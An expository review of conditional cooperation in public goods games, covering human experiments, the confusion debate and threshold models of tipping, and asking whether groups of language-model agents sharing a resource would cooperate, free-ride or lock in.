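# Conditional cooperation, tipping points and the cooperation of AI agents in groups

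## The game, the agents and the question

Conditional cooperation is the tendency to give more to a shared purpose when others give more, and less when they give less. Economists have studied it in people for decades, mostly with an experiment called the public goods game. Companies and individuals now also run AI agents, programs in which a language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text) decides what to do and does it with software tools. Many of these agents use the same computers, files and services, and a group of them can look after a shared resource or run it down, as a group of people can. It is an open question whether the ideas that explain how groups of people behave also predict how groups of AI agents will.

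### The public goods game

In the standard, linear version each of N players receives the same endowment, e. Each decides privately how much of it to put into a common pool and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r and splits the result equally among all N players, whatever each of them put in. A player who gives c, in a group that gives C in total, ends the round with

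payoff = e − c + m × C, where m = r / N.

The marginal per-capita return, m, is the amount a contributor gets back from each unit contributed. The game is a dilemma only if m lies strictly between 1/N and 1, a condition that *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) includes in its definition. If m were above 1, contributors would gain by giving, and if it were below 1/N, giving would reduce the group's total and nobody should want it.

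With five players, 12 units each and a pool that doubles, m is 2/5, or 0.4. The other players may contribute anything from nothing to all their units, and the payoffs are as follows.

| The other four players | Payoff from giving 0 | Payoff from giving 12 |
|---|---|---|
| all give 12 | 31.2 | 24 |
| all give 0 | 12 | 4.8 |

In both rows, giving everything costs the player 7.2 units, because the player gives 12 and gets only 4.8 back. A player who cares only about money therefore gives nothing. But if all five do this, each ends with 12 units, whereas each would end with 24 if they all gave everything. Universal free-riding is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no player can gain by changing course alone. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) derives this for any multiplier between 1 and N.

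A player loses 7.2 by giving in both rows. Generous partners make the player richer but do not reduce this loss. The money payoffs do not change abruptly at three givers or at four, so if a group playing this game has a threshold, it must come from how the players respond to one another.

The return to each player also depends on group size. When the pool is doubled, each unit contributed returns 0.4 to each player in a group of five and 0.02 in a group of a hundred, although the group as a whole gains the same amount. Experimenters choose different multipliers and group sizes. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, used groups of ten and tripled the pool, for a return of 0.3. "The public goods game" is therefore a family of games, and a result from one of them may not hold in a much larger group.

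### Describing players and groups

A free-rider contributes nothing and still takes a share of the pool. A conditional cooperator contributes more when others contribute more, or when they expect others to. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) looked for conditional cooperators by asking each participant how much they would contribute at every possible average contribution of the others. Each participant's answers form a schedule. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) summarised each schedule partly by its slope.

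That slope, called the response slope, is how much a player's contribution changes when the others' average changes by one unit. A player who exactly matches the others has a slope of 1. A free-rider has a slope of 0, and so does a player who gives the full endowment every time, because the slope measures responsiveness, not generosity. An AI agent that contributes half its endowment in every round, whatever the others do, looks fairly cooperative on average but is not a conditional cooperator.

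A tipping point is an unstable threshold. The CORE Econ textbook chapter *Unit 8 Economic dynamics* illustrates this with a ball balanced on top of a hill, where a small push in either direction sends it further that way. If a group's tipping point is an average contribution of 7 units, contributions rise from a start of 7.2 and fall from a start of 6.8. Mutual influence alone does not guarantee a tipping point, because players can respond to each other in every round and still drift to the same middling level from any starting point.

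Early share means the fraction of a population that contributes above a set level in the first round or rounds. Groups with the same early average can have different early shares. If the level is 6 units, a group that opens with contributions of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 has an early share of 80 percent, and one that opens with 12, 12, 2, 2 and 2 has an early share of 40 percent, though both average 6. Anyone who claims that an early majority decides a group's future has to state the level and justify it.

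A seed agent is a planted member who contributes fully in every round, whatever others do. Hu and colleagues placed simple bots of this kind, which they call anchoring agents, among players run by language models. A seed raises the group's average even if it influences nobody. Replacing one of five players who each give 5 with a seed giving 12 raises the average from 5 to 6.4, with no change in the other four. Hu and colleagues remove this effect by leaving the bots out of their analysis. The interesting question is how the remaining players behave, first with the seeds present and then without them.

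Lock-in is a pattern that persists after whatever started it has gone. Slow convergence can look like lock-in. Imagine two groups that both tend towards an average of 6 units and close a tenth of the remaining gap in each round. One starts at 12 and the other at 2. After ten rounds they are at about 8.1 and 4.6, and a researcher who stopped there could mistake the difference for lock-in. After fifty rounds both are at about 6. In *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2005) makes the general point that the past can affect the outcome in every period without affecting where the process ends up. The past can matter in the long run only if the process has more than one possible long-run outcome.

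Seeds can also make a temporary rise in cooperation look like lock-in. A group's cooperation may rise when the seeds arrive, stay high while they remain, and fall when they leave. The only way to distinguish this from a lasting change is to remove the seeds and run enough further rounds.

Page uses "lock-in" in a narrower sense, for a choice that becomes the best one just because everyone else has made it, as with a standard keyboard layout. Giving cannot become the best choice financially in this way in the linear public goods game, because it costs the same however many others give. If cooperation locks in there, something other than the payoffs of a single round must sustain it, such as expectations, habits, or the prospect of later rounds.

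### Three ways in which a group of AI agents can change

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers that training sets, and on its context, which is the text it sees when it acts, including any history of earlier rounds. An agent with fixed weights can still change its behaviour from round to round, because the history in its context grows. It may give more after reading that four partners gave everything, and less after reading that they gave nothing. This adjustment is fast, but it disappears if the history is deleted, unless the agents also keep a shared record (a file, message board or history that several of them read and write). The next agent then picks up the adjustment from that record.

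Training on reward changes an agent's weights, so its effects remain after the context is cleared. The agents play, the training procedure scores the results, and whatever behavior tended to come before a high score becomes more likely.

The remaining route is replacement, which needs no change inside any model. A user whose assistant does badly copies the prompt of someone whose assistant does well, or switches to another model, and developers withdraw old versions and release new ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats such replacement, like training, as a selection pressure on AI agents. Copying whatever earns more is called payoff-based imitation, and it can lead to quite different outcomes from copying whatever most others do.

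The three routes need not lead to the same outcome, since each depends on a different signal. Reaction to context depends on how the model interprets the history, and earnings matter only if the model takes them into account. Training depends on the agent's own score. In the worked round, giving costs 7.2 units whatever the partners do, so training that rewards each agent only for its own payoff in that round pushes it towards giving nothing, even if the model began as a faithful conditional cooperator. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) reports a change of this kind in two-player games, where models that were initially inclined to cooperate became greedy once each trained on its own reward.

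Reward training does not always make agents greedy, though. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same conflict between private and joint gain. With the game and payoffs unchanged, networks that met a varied mix of partners during training ended up cooperating, while those that met only another learner ended up defecting against each other.

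With payoff-based imitation, the outcome depends on whose payoffs agents compare. In a group of four full contributors and one free-rider, the free-rider earns 31.2 and the others earn 19.2 each, so an agent that copies the top earner will free-ride. Comparing payoffs across groups can instead lead agents to copy contributors, because members of a group of full contributors earn 24 each and members of a group of free-riders earn 12. An experiment that shows how models with fixed weights react over ten rounds is therefore weak evidence about how months of retraining, or of users switching products, would change the same population.

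### A shared service

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which many people's assistants share a rate-limited service, a program that answers requests over a network and can handle only so many at a time. Each assistant can send requests aggressively for its own user or hold back. If too many send aggressively, the service throttles them and everyone's answers arrive late. The assistants do not know one another, have no way to agree on a norm, and act too quickly and too often for their users to approve each request.

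In this setting, an assistant contributes by holding back. It might send fewer requests, reuse an answer it already has, or put off a job that can wait. Its own user then gets slower or less thorough results, while all users share the capacity it frees. An assistant free-rides when it takes as much as the service will give and relies on others to hold back. Piche and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which automated crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and knocked some offline.

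The parallel with the linear game is imperfect in two ways that matter for tipping. First, an extra request does no harm to a service with spare capacity but may sharply slow one at its limit. The payoffs can therefore have a threshold even if no agent responds to any other, so a sudden collapse of the service would not show that the agents had tipped. Second, players in an experiment learn what their group gave, while an assistant may notice only that answers have become slow. This could mean that others are overusing the service, that a machine has failed, or that demand is routinely high at that hour. One assistant may respond by holding back while another sends every request twice.

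### The prediction

The reason for thinking about thresholds at all is a large experiment with human groups. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, report that groups of Honduran villagers who began with an early majority of high contributors usually finished high. Carried over to AI agents, the idea becomes a chain of four claims:

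1. Agents respond to what their peers contribute.
2. Those responses add up to a tipping point for the group.
3. An early majority of contributors is enough to carry the group past it.
4. The resulting pattern lasts.

Each of these claims can be false while the others hold or appear to hold. For example, agents may look cooperative without responding to their peers. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examines whether language-model agents adjust to their circumstances or act on relatively fixed defaults. It notes that a prompt giving both a group target and a number of rounds may suggest an equal split, and an agent that just reproduces that split will look cooperative. A group of such agents could maintain a high level of apparent cooperation indefinitely without influencing one another, so an early majority would have no effect on the other members.

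Early evidence gives some reason to doubt that agents resemble people in this respect. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a simulated player modelled on human conditional cooperators cut its contributions from 48 percent of its endowment to 7 percent over a repeated public goods game, a decline typical of people. Contributions from ten of the eleven language models in the same environment did not decline. The models may still be responding to their partners, because contributions can hold steady in a group where everyone matches everyone else, but the way people's contributions change over a game is a poor guide to how the models' will.

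Even if the agents respond to each other's cooperation, their responses may be too weak to create a tipping point. In that case every group moves toward the same level of cooperation, and a good start only delays its arrival there. Or a tipping point may exist but lie at 90 percent of members, or shift with the size of the group and the wording of the prompt, so that a bare majority is not enough. A group that passes its tipping point may also fall back below it. The history may grow too long for the agents' context and lose its early rounds, the operator may withdraw seed agents that were part of the majority, or a new model may replace the current one, with different habits and no memory of what its predecessors did.

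## How people adjust their giving to what others give

The evidence that people respond to what others in their group contribute comes largely from one experimental design. It is hard to tell from ordinary play whether they do. Someone who gives 5 tokens out of 20 may be unwilling to give more, or may be willing to match the others but expect them to give little. In a repeated game, the same person may also be giving now in the hope that partners will give more later.

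### The contribution table

Fischbacher and colleagues got round this with a variant of the economist Reinhard Selten's strategy method, in which players state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Every token in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to each member. After correctly answering ten questions about the payoffs, each student made two decisions without knowing what the others had decided. They chose a single contribution between 0 and 20 tokens, and they filled in a table with what they would give for each of the 21 possible average contributions by the other three, rounded to a whole token.

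The experimenters made earnings depend on the tables, because people may fill in a table carelessly if their answers have no consequences. Once everyone had finished, a participant rolled a four-sided die to select one member of each group. That member's table determined his or her contribution, while the other three gave their plain contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8, an average of 6. If the selected member had written 5 beside 6, the pool receives 23 tokens and that member earns 20 − 5 + 0.4 × 23 = 24.2. Writing 0 would have earned 27.2. Each token contributed returns only 0.4 tokens to the contributor, whatever the others give, so a player who wants only money and understands the game writes 0 in all 21 entries. Reputation cannot explain any other answer, because the students knew they would play only once.

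Half the students (22 of 44) filled in tables in which their own contributions rose with the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues counted these students as conditional cooperators, allowing small dips as long as the upward trend was statistically strong. Thirteen students (about 30 percent) wrote only zeros. Six (14 percent) had hump-shaped tables, in which they roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less the more the others gave. The remaining three fit none of these patterns.

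Only four of the conditional cooperators fully matched their partners at every entry, and only 11.9 percent of the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than the average the student was responding to. Fischbacher and colleagues call this conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias. The bias considerably affects what happens to a group over time.

The sample of 44 students was small, but the pattern has held up in replications. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Because the replications had not all used the same criteria to classify people, Thöni and Volk reclassified everyone under tighter definitions. Conditional cooperation remained the most common type, with a mean share of 62 percent, and free-riding was frequent. People who gave a fixed positive amount whatever the others did were very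 rare, so a human group would hardly ever include a player like a seed agent by chance.

### Why giving declines

People may not play the way they indicated in a table filled in once, about hypothetical partners. To check, Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 students both fill in the table and play ten rounds of the ordinary game, in groups reshuffled after each round. Half the sessions began with the table and half with the game. In every round, the students also guessed what the others would give on average, and earned a little extra for accuracy. A student's table and guess together predict what that student will give in that round. For example, a student who expects 8 and wrote 6 beside 8 in the table should give 6.

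Contributions fell in all six sessions. The forecasts were informative but a little too low, because people gave an amount between their own table entry and a full match of what they expected others to give. This extra generosity faded. Excluding the tenth of students whose tables fitted no type, the weight on the table entry rose from about 0.4 in the first five rounds to 0.6 in the last five, while the weight on matching expectations fell.

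A player's new expectation of what the others would give was roughly 57 percent of the old expectation plus 42 percent of what the others had just given. The two weights add up to almost one, so expectations fell because players had seen others give less, not because players became more pessimistic on their own.

Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the game under different assumptions to find out why contributions declined. Contributions stayed at the opening level of about 8 tokens when simulated players gave exactly what they expected others to give. When the players followed the real students' tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Giving every player the same average table made little difference until the last rounds. Imperfect matching was enough to make contributions fall, and free-riders only sped up the decline.

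A small calculation shows why. Suppose four players start by giving 8 tokens each, and then each gives 90 percent of what the other three averaged in the previous round. If a free-rider replaces one of them, each remaining player sees two contributors and a zero. The average of those is two-thirds of what the player gave, so each player's contribution falls to 60 percent of its previous level every round. The first two columns of figures below show what each player other than the free-rider contributes. The last two use the average schedule that Fischbacher and Gächter estimated from their students' tables, 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average, for groups in which all four players follow it.

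| Round | Four players matching at 90% | Three such players and a free-rider | Average schedule, starting at 8 | Average schedule, starting at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Giving in the first group falls by more than half in ten rounds, even though no player is especially selfish. The average schedule produces a steeper drop, partly because the average includes the free-riders' zeros, which lower its slope. Real contributions fell more slowly than this because people only partly revise their expectations. For example, a player who expected 8 and then saw 4.4 would next expect about 6.5.

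In the last two columns, a group that starts by giving everything and a group that starts at 8 tokens both settle near 1.7, because the average schedule has only one level at which giving holds steady. A generous start raises giving for only a few rounds, so a group whose members all follow this schedule has no tipping point.

The simulation tracks the session averages almost perfectly, but this is an easier test than forecasting a new group, because Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the simulation's weights from the same ten rounds it reproduces. The tables also predict groups much better than individuals. The correlation between the slope of a student's table and the slope of that student's actual response to expectations was only 0.39.

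### Giving to computers

People with rising tables may misunderstand how to make money in the game. So far, we have assumed that they want to treat others as others treat them. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) tested 72 people who knew their partners were computers. Computers gain nothing from contributions and cannot be treated fairly or unfairly, yet people divided into the same types as in the earlier experiments with human partners. Those who misunderstood how to make the most money gave more, and the usual control questions did not guarantee that people understood. In Oxford University's announcement, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew said that many supposed conditional cooperators appeared to think that generosity would make them money.

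Such a mistake would produce a rising table. In some games, people earn more by giving, provided enough others give too. Someone who takes the linear game for one of those will think they can earn most by giving when the others give and holding back when they do not. A selfish person who makes this mistake therefore writes the same table as a fair-minded person who understands the rules.

The 2016 experiment compared its participants' tables with those of people in other studies, so it could not show how the same person treats humans and computers. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin, 2022), 845 people in Lausanne filled in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that would contribute at random. Before the computer version, participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that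 they were in a group with only the computer.

| | Human partners | Computer partners |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free-riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average entry, as a share of the endowment | 34% | 30% |

Someone who understands the game and matches others out of fairness should give conditionally to humans and nothing to computers. Only 7 percent of participants did that, while 65 percent gave conditionally to both and 9 percent gave nothing to either. The layout of the task also affected giving. The experimenters filled the tables with 20s in advance for 64 participants, and only one participant changed every entry to zero for the computers, although doing so was free and would have earned more money.

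The 7 percent is not a reliable measure of how many people care about fairness, because some people may have a habit of reciprocating so strong that it operates even where it makes no sense, as when people thank a machine. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin consider this possibility but argue that it would not support the usual interpretation. If a habit can misfire with computers, it can also misfire in a one-off game with strangers, and then the table reflects the habit and is weak evidence of what the person wants to happen to the others.

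### The replies

*Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2024) is the main defence of the older view. Wang and colleagues gave participants ten control questions with feedback and let nobody proceed without answering correctly. By their own measure, only 2.5 percent of participants in one experiment and 4 percent in the other still misunderstood the game. Types now differed significantly between human and computer partners, and people gave more to humans. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining giving to computers may come from social norms.

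But the low figures depend heavily on the question. Wang and colleagues asked how much to contribute to maximise your own benefit when the other members have put in 30 units. The 2016 experiment had asked whether the amount that earns a player most depends on what the others contribute. Someone who understands the game would answer "nothing" to the first question and "no" to the second. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74 percent of participants in Wang's second experiment got the 2016 question wrong, even after passing the quiz. Some of them may have believed that their own contribution could influence the others within the same round. Strømland and colleagues also cite a much larger study, with 2,042 participants, in which about 40 percent failed a question similar to Wang's.

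Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, point out that Wang and colleagues credit their thorough instructions with removing the confusion but ran no comparison group with ordinary instructions. They add that measured confusion changes considerably when the experimenter describes the same game as taking from a pool instead of giving to it. In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues maintained that experimenters should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation. That is sound advice for designing experiments, but it does not show how much of the existing data confusion explains.

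*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* (Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher, 2023) tested for confusion more directly by telling some participants which strategies maximise individual income and which maximise the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on their contribution tables, or on their contributions and expectations in a repeated game. If most conditional giving were a mistake about how to earn money, the information ought to have reduced it. This is the best evidence that confusion alone doesn't explain conditional giving, though people can read a sentence about payoffs without taking it in, as the quiz results show.

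Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, tried to divide conditional giving among its possible causes. They attribute at least 40 percent of it to residual factors, which include confusion and the influence of whatever number is on the screen. Most of the rest comes from dislike of unequal outcomes, with some from conformity and very little from reciprocity. The division assumes that the causes add up, which they may not. Still, a mixed explanation fits the evidence better than either extreme, because people do give more to humans than to computers, but the difference in Lausanne was small.

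### Learning from payoffs

If people start out confused, they may give less over time because they learn what giving costs them. Burton-Chellew and co-authors call this payoff-based learning. According to the researchers' account for PsyPost, players whose earnings rose keep changing their giving in the same direction, and players whose earnings fell reverse direction. This rule helped explain individual decisions in all three versions of the game they examined, while a rule that counted other players' earnings as success explained none of them.

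Such learning would take a number of rounds, because a player's earnings also depend on what the others give. With a return of 0.4 per token, a player who cuts a contribution by 5 tokens gains 3. But if each of the three partners happens to give 3 tokens less in the same round, the player loses 3.6 and earns less than before.

Giving in repeated games may decline because conditional cooperators are disappointed by what others give, or because confused players learn that giving less earns them more. The usual experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because participants generally see both what their groupmates gave and what they themselves earned. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information in a repeated game with 616 participants, and information about payoffs produced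 the larger decline. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared the rates of decline implied by the two explanations with those observed across 237 published games, and found that payoff-based learning fitted best.

Fischbacher and Gächter recall an older experiment by the economist James Andreoni that is hard to reconcile with this view. Contributions recovered when the game restarted, but people who had learned that giving loses money should not have forgotten it during the pause. Hope that the others would start afresh is a more natural explanation for the recovery, so learning about payoffs is unlikely to be the full explanation either.

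### Whether the tables themselves change

In Fischbacher and Gächter's account, a person's table stays fixed and only their expectations change. They had some evidence for this, because students who filled in the table after ten rounds of play produced much the same range of tables as students who filled it in beforehand. But each student filled it in only once, so individuals' tables could have changed during play while the overall mix stayed the same.

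Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, examined this directly by asking for the table in each of ten rounds. To keep the table short, they used a two-player game in which each player had 100 tokens and could transfer 0, 50 or 100 of them to the other, who received three times the amount. The second player stated a response to each of the three possible transfers. The 134 participants in Trento changed partners every round and had practised against computers that moved at random.

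Only 26 percent of the players kept the same responses throughout. Andreozzi and colleagues called a player stable if the type shown in the first round was also the player's most frequent type in the last five. Of the players who began by giving nothing regardless of what others gave, 77 percent were stable, compared with 30 percent of those who began by matching others' giving exactly. Nearly all the changes were from conditional cooperation to unconditional refusal to give. Telling players how their partner had filled in the table did not affect this shift.

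Giving can therefore fall both because people expect less of others and because some become less willing to match what they expect. The second change is harder to undo, because people who now write zeros in every row will not give again even if others do, while conditional cooperators who only expect less of the group will. It is uncertain how far the result applies to larger groups, since the game had two players who moved in turn. Filling in the table ten times may also teach people something that ordinary play does not.

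### What a schedule can forecast

A schedule is useful for prediction even if nobody knows why a person filled it in that way. Suppose two players both write 5 beside an average of 6, one out of fairness and the other because she thinks it will earn her more. If both expect the others to give an average of 6 in the next round, both will probably give about 5, so an experimenter can forecast the group's total without knowing their motives. Similarly, an experimenter can measure a language model's response slope by varying what its partners give, and use the slope to forecast the model's play without deciding whether the model has anything like a sense of fairness.

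People's motives for giving start to matter when we want to predict what they will do under new conditions. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports that most people who move second in a two-player game change their strategy when the payoffs change. They cooperate conditionally more often when defecting would gain them less or hurt the first player more, so a schedule measured at one return is an unreliable guide to play at another. The schedule may also become less reliable over time. After forty rounds in which players can see their earnings, someone who gave in the mistaken belief that it would earn them more has had ample chance to learn otherwise, while a fair-minded player has learned nothing new about the payoffs.

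## When responding to others creates a tipping point

A contribution schedule predicts what one player will do next. Predicting where a group will end up is harder, because members respond in each round to what the group gave in the previous one. Whether the group has a tipping point depends on the shape of its members' schedules.

### One resting level

Suppose the members of a group can each give between 0 and 10 units, and the group's average, c, changes from round to round by the rule

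next c = 0.5 + 0.8 × c.

These members are conditional cooperators with a response slope of 0.8. If the average is 2.5, the next average is 0.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.5, so giving stays there. From any other level, average giving moves a fifth of the remaining distance to 2.5 each round. Two groups that start at 8 and 2 are 0.64 units apart after ten rounds.

A steeper slope slows this convergence. With a slope of 0.95 and a constant of 0.125, the resting level is still 2.5, but the same two groups are 3.6 units apart after ten rounds.

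| Rounds after the start | Slope 0.8, from 8 | Slope 0.8, from 2 | Slope 0.95, from 8 | Slope 0.95, from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A ten-round study of the steeper case would show one group giving more than twice as much as the other, a gap that could be mistaken for lock-in.

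Less regular schedules lead to the same result. If every member changes their giving by less than one unit when the others' average changes by one, two groups with the same mix of members cannot settle at different levels, because any gap between them keeps shrinking. A tipping point therefore requires some members to respond more than one-for-one over some range. For example, a member might give nothing when the others average 4 and everything when they average 6.

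Slow convergence can also look like a split into two camps. *Dynamics of collective action to conserve a large common-pool resource* (Andersson, Bratsberg and colleagues, 2020) simulates agents whose neighbours in a network influence how cooperative they are, while a weak outside pressure favours cooperation. Most agents started as defectors. They quickly sorted themselves into clusters of firm cooperators and firm defectors, and average cooperation fell. Then the clusters of defectors slowly dissolved at their edges until everyone cooperated. An observer who stopped early would have seen a polarised population with less cooperation than at the start, and no sign that everyone would eventually cooperate.

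### Permanent seeds in the linear model

Now let seed agents that give 10 in every round take a fifth of the seats. The other members respond as before to the group's average, seeds included. The average settles where

average = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.8 × average),

which is about 6.7. Swapping a fifth of the members for seeds would raise the average only from 2.5 to 4 if nobody reacted. The rest of the rise comes from the ordinary members, who more than double their giving, from 2.5 to 5.8. The seeds really do influence them.

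But the seeds' effect fades once ordinary members replace them. Giving again holds steady only at 2.5, and by the tenth round without seeds the average is down to 2.9. With the steeper slope of 0.95, the seeds lift the average to 8.75, and in the tenth round after they leave it is still 6.2. That is more than twice the original level, but it would be wrong to call it lock-in, because giving is still falling back towards 2.5.

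### A threshold model

The standard model of tipping in groups comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It covers choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot, and gives each person a threshold, which is the share of the group that must join before that person does. Suppose a crowd of 100 has thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot stops at one person. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

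If r is the share that has joined so far, the share in the next step is the share of people whose thresholds are at or below r. Nobody who has joined drops out again in this simple version, so it cannot show whether cooperation lasts. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, adapted the model by dividing the population into people who certainly act, people who never act, and people whose choice depends on others. The number acting in the next step is then

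R(t+1) = A + C × F(R(t)),

where A is the number who certainly act, C is the number whose choice depends on others, and F is the fraction of thresholds that the current number of actors has reached.

A group of this kind might have 20 percent of members who always give, 20 percent who never give, and 60 percent who give when at least half of the group gave in the last round and stop when fewer did. If fewer than half gave last time, only the unconditional givers give, and the share giving is 20 percent. If at least half gave, the conditional members join them, and the share is 80 percent. In either case, the share then stays the same indefinitely.

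The first round determines which outcome the group reaches. Conditional members have no history to respond to, so they act on what they expect others to do. If half of them give, they make up 30 percent of the group and the unconditional givers another 20 percent, which is just enough for giving to rise to 80 percent. If slightly fewer of them give, it falls to 20 percent.

Seeds can also lift a group out of the low state, but it takes many. Seeds that replace members at random displace some of the unconditional givers, so if seeds fill a share s of the seats, the share giving is s + 0.2 × (1 − s). This reaches one half when s is 37.5 percent, and the conditional members then join in. When the seeds leave and ordinary members return, 80 percent of the group keeps giving. This is true lock-in, because each conditional member now gives because the others do.

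The table compares the contributions of ordinary members in the two models, excluding the seeds' contributions. Each group starts from its low resting level, and the "later" columns show the level at which it settles long after the seeds have left.

| Share of seeds | Linear model (slope 0.8): average giving, with seeds | Linear model: later | Threshold model: share giving, with seeds | Threshold model: later |
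|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 2.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 5.8 | 2.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 6.6 | 2.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 7.1 | 2.5 | 80% | 80% |

A pilot study with 20 percent seeds would therefore look like a success in the linear model, even though the effect is temporary. The same study would look like a failure in the threshold model, where 40 percent seeds would have changed the group permanently.

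The result also depends on how the seeds are removed. Suppose seeds fill 40 percent of the seats and, instead of being replaced by ordinary members, stay and give nothing. Four in five of the other members would usually give, but those givers are only 48 percent of the whole group. That is below half, so the conditional members stop giving and cooperation collapses. An experimenter who switches the seeds off in this way turns them into a large block of free-riders, so a collapse would not show that the earlier cooperation depended on the seeds.

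The high state can survive losses that would have prevented it from forming. If every unconditional giver became a free-rider, the conditional members alone would make up 60 percent and would keep each other giving. But if nobody had been giving, they could never have started without unconditional givers or seeds. Wiedermann and colleagues find the same asymmetry, known as hysteresis, in their equation. Once the population has tipped, it can stay tipped after the committed group shrinks again. They derive this from the equation's resting points, not from their network simulations, in which active members could not become inactive.

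### Where the curve crosses the diagonal

The same condition applies in both models and can be shown on a graph with this round's giving on the horizontal axis and the next round's on the vertical axis. The group's response curve shows how much the group will give next round for each level of giving this round, and the diagonal marks where the two amounts are equal. Giving rises where the curve is above the diagonal and falls where it is below.

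If a rising curve crosses the diagonal from above, a group slightly to either side of the crossing moves back to it. If the curve crosses from below, the group moves further away, up if it started above the crossing and down if it started below, so the crossing is a tipping point. The line 0.5 + 0.8c crosses only once, from above, so it has no tipping point. In the threshold model, the curve is flat at 20 percent until it reaches one half, where it jumps over the diagonal to 80 percent and is flat again, so the tipping point is at one half.

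Small changes in a population can create or remove a crossing. Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 people with normally distributed thresholds, kept the mean at 25 and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation rose towards 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. Just past that value it jumped to nearly 100, because the lower resting point, where the riot had previously stopped, merged with the tipping point and both disappeared.

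Where a tipping point falls therefore depends on the group and its situation. Papamichalis and colleagues put the critical early share in Honduras at about 60 percent, and experiments on committed minorities in human groups have suggested about 25 percent, but neither number is a special value in the theory. In one of Wiedermann and colleagues' simulations, 56 percent of people were open to acting at all. A committed group of about 5 percent set off a cascade when the others needed a fifth of their neighbours to act first, but no committed group of any size did when they needed half.

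A population of copies of one language model may lack the variety of thresholds on which Granovetter's chain reactions depend. If all the copies respond in the same way, the group's curve is the same as the single model's, and an experimenter can look for a point where it crosses the diagonal by measuring that model's response at many levels of giving. Measuring only the average slope would not be enough, because a curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle can have a modest average slope and still cross the diagonal from below.

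Granovetter notes that a threshold model is of little interest if nearly all thresholds are at 0 or 100 percent, because people's behaviour then does not depend on what others do. He also assumes that nobody who joins at one level of participation would leave at a higher one. The six Zurich students with hump-shaped tables did not fit this assumption, because they gave less once others gave a lot. If a group has enough such members, its participation can keep rising and falling without settling.

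### Noise and group size

People make mistakes, change their minds and misread what others did, and language models give varying answers to the same prompt. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added such noise to Granovetter's model at the critical spread of 12.2 and let people drop out after joining. Without noise, about a quarter of simulated groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With an average error rate of about 3 percent, all of them reached full participation within 25 steps, because people who occasionally joined by mistake filled the small gaps between thresholds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten steps, while groups of ten remained hard to predict even after 100 steps.

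So noise can make behaviour more predictable, and here it did so by erasing the difference between groups that had stalled and groups that had not. Whether it does this elsewhere depends on the gap between the low state and the tipping point. Macy and Evtushenko studied the case where the curve barely touches the diagonal. The gap is much wider in the 20/60/20 group, where 30 percent of the members would have to give by mistake in the same round to lift the group out of the low state.

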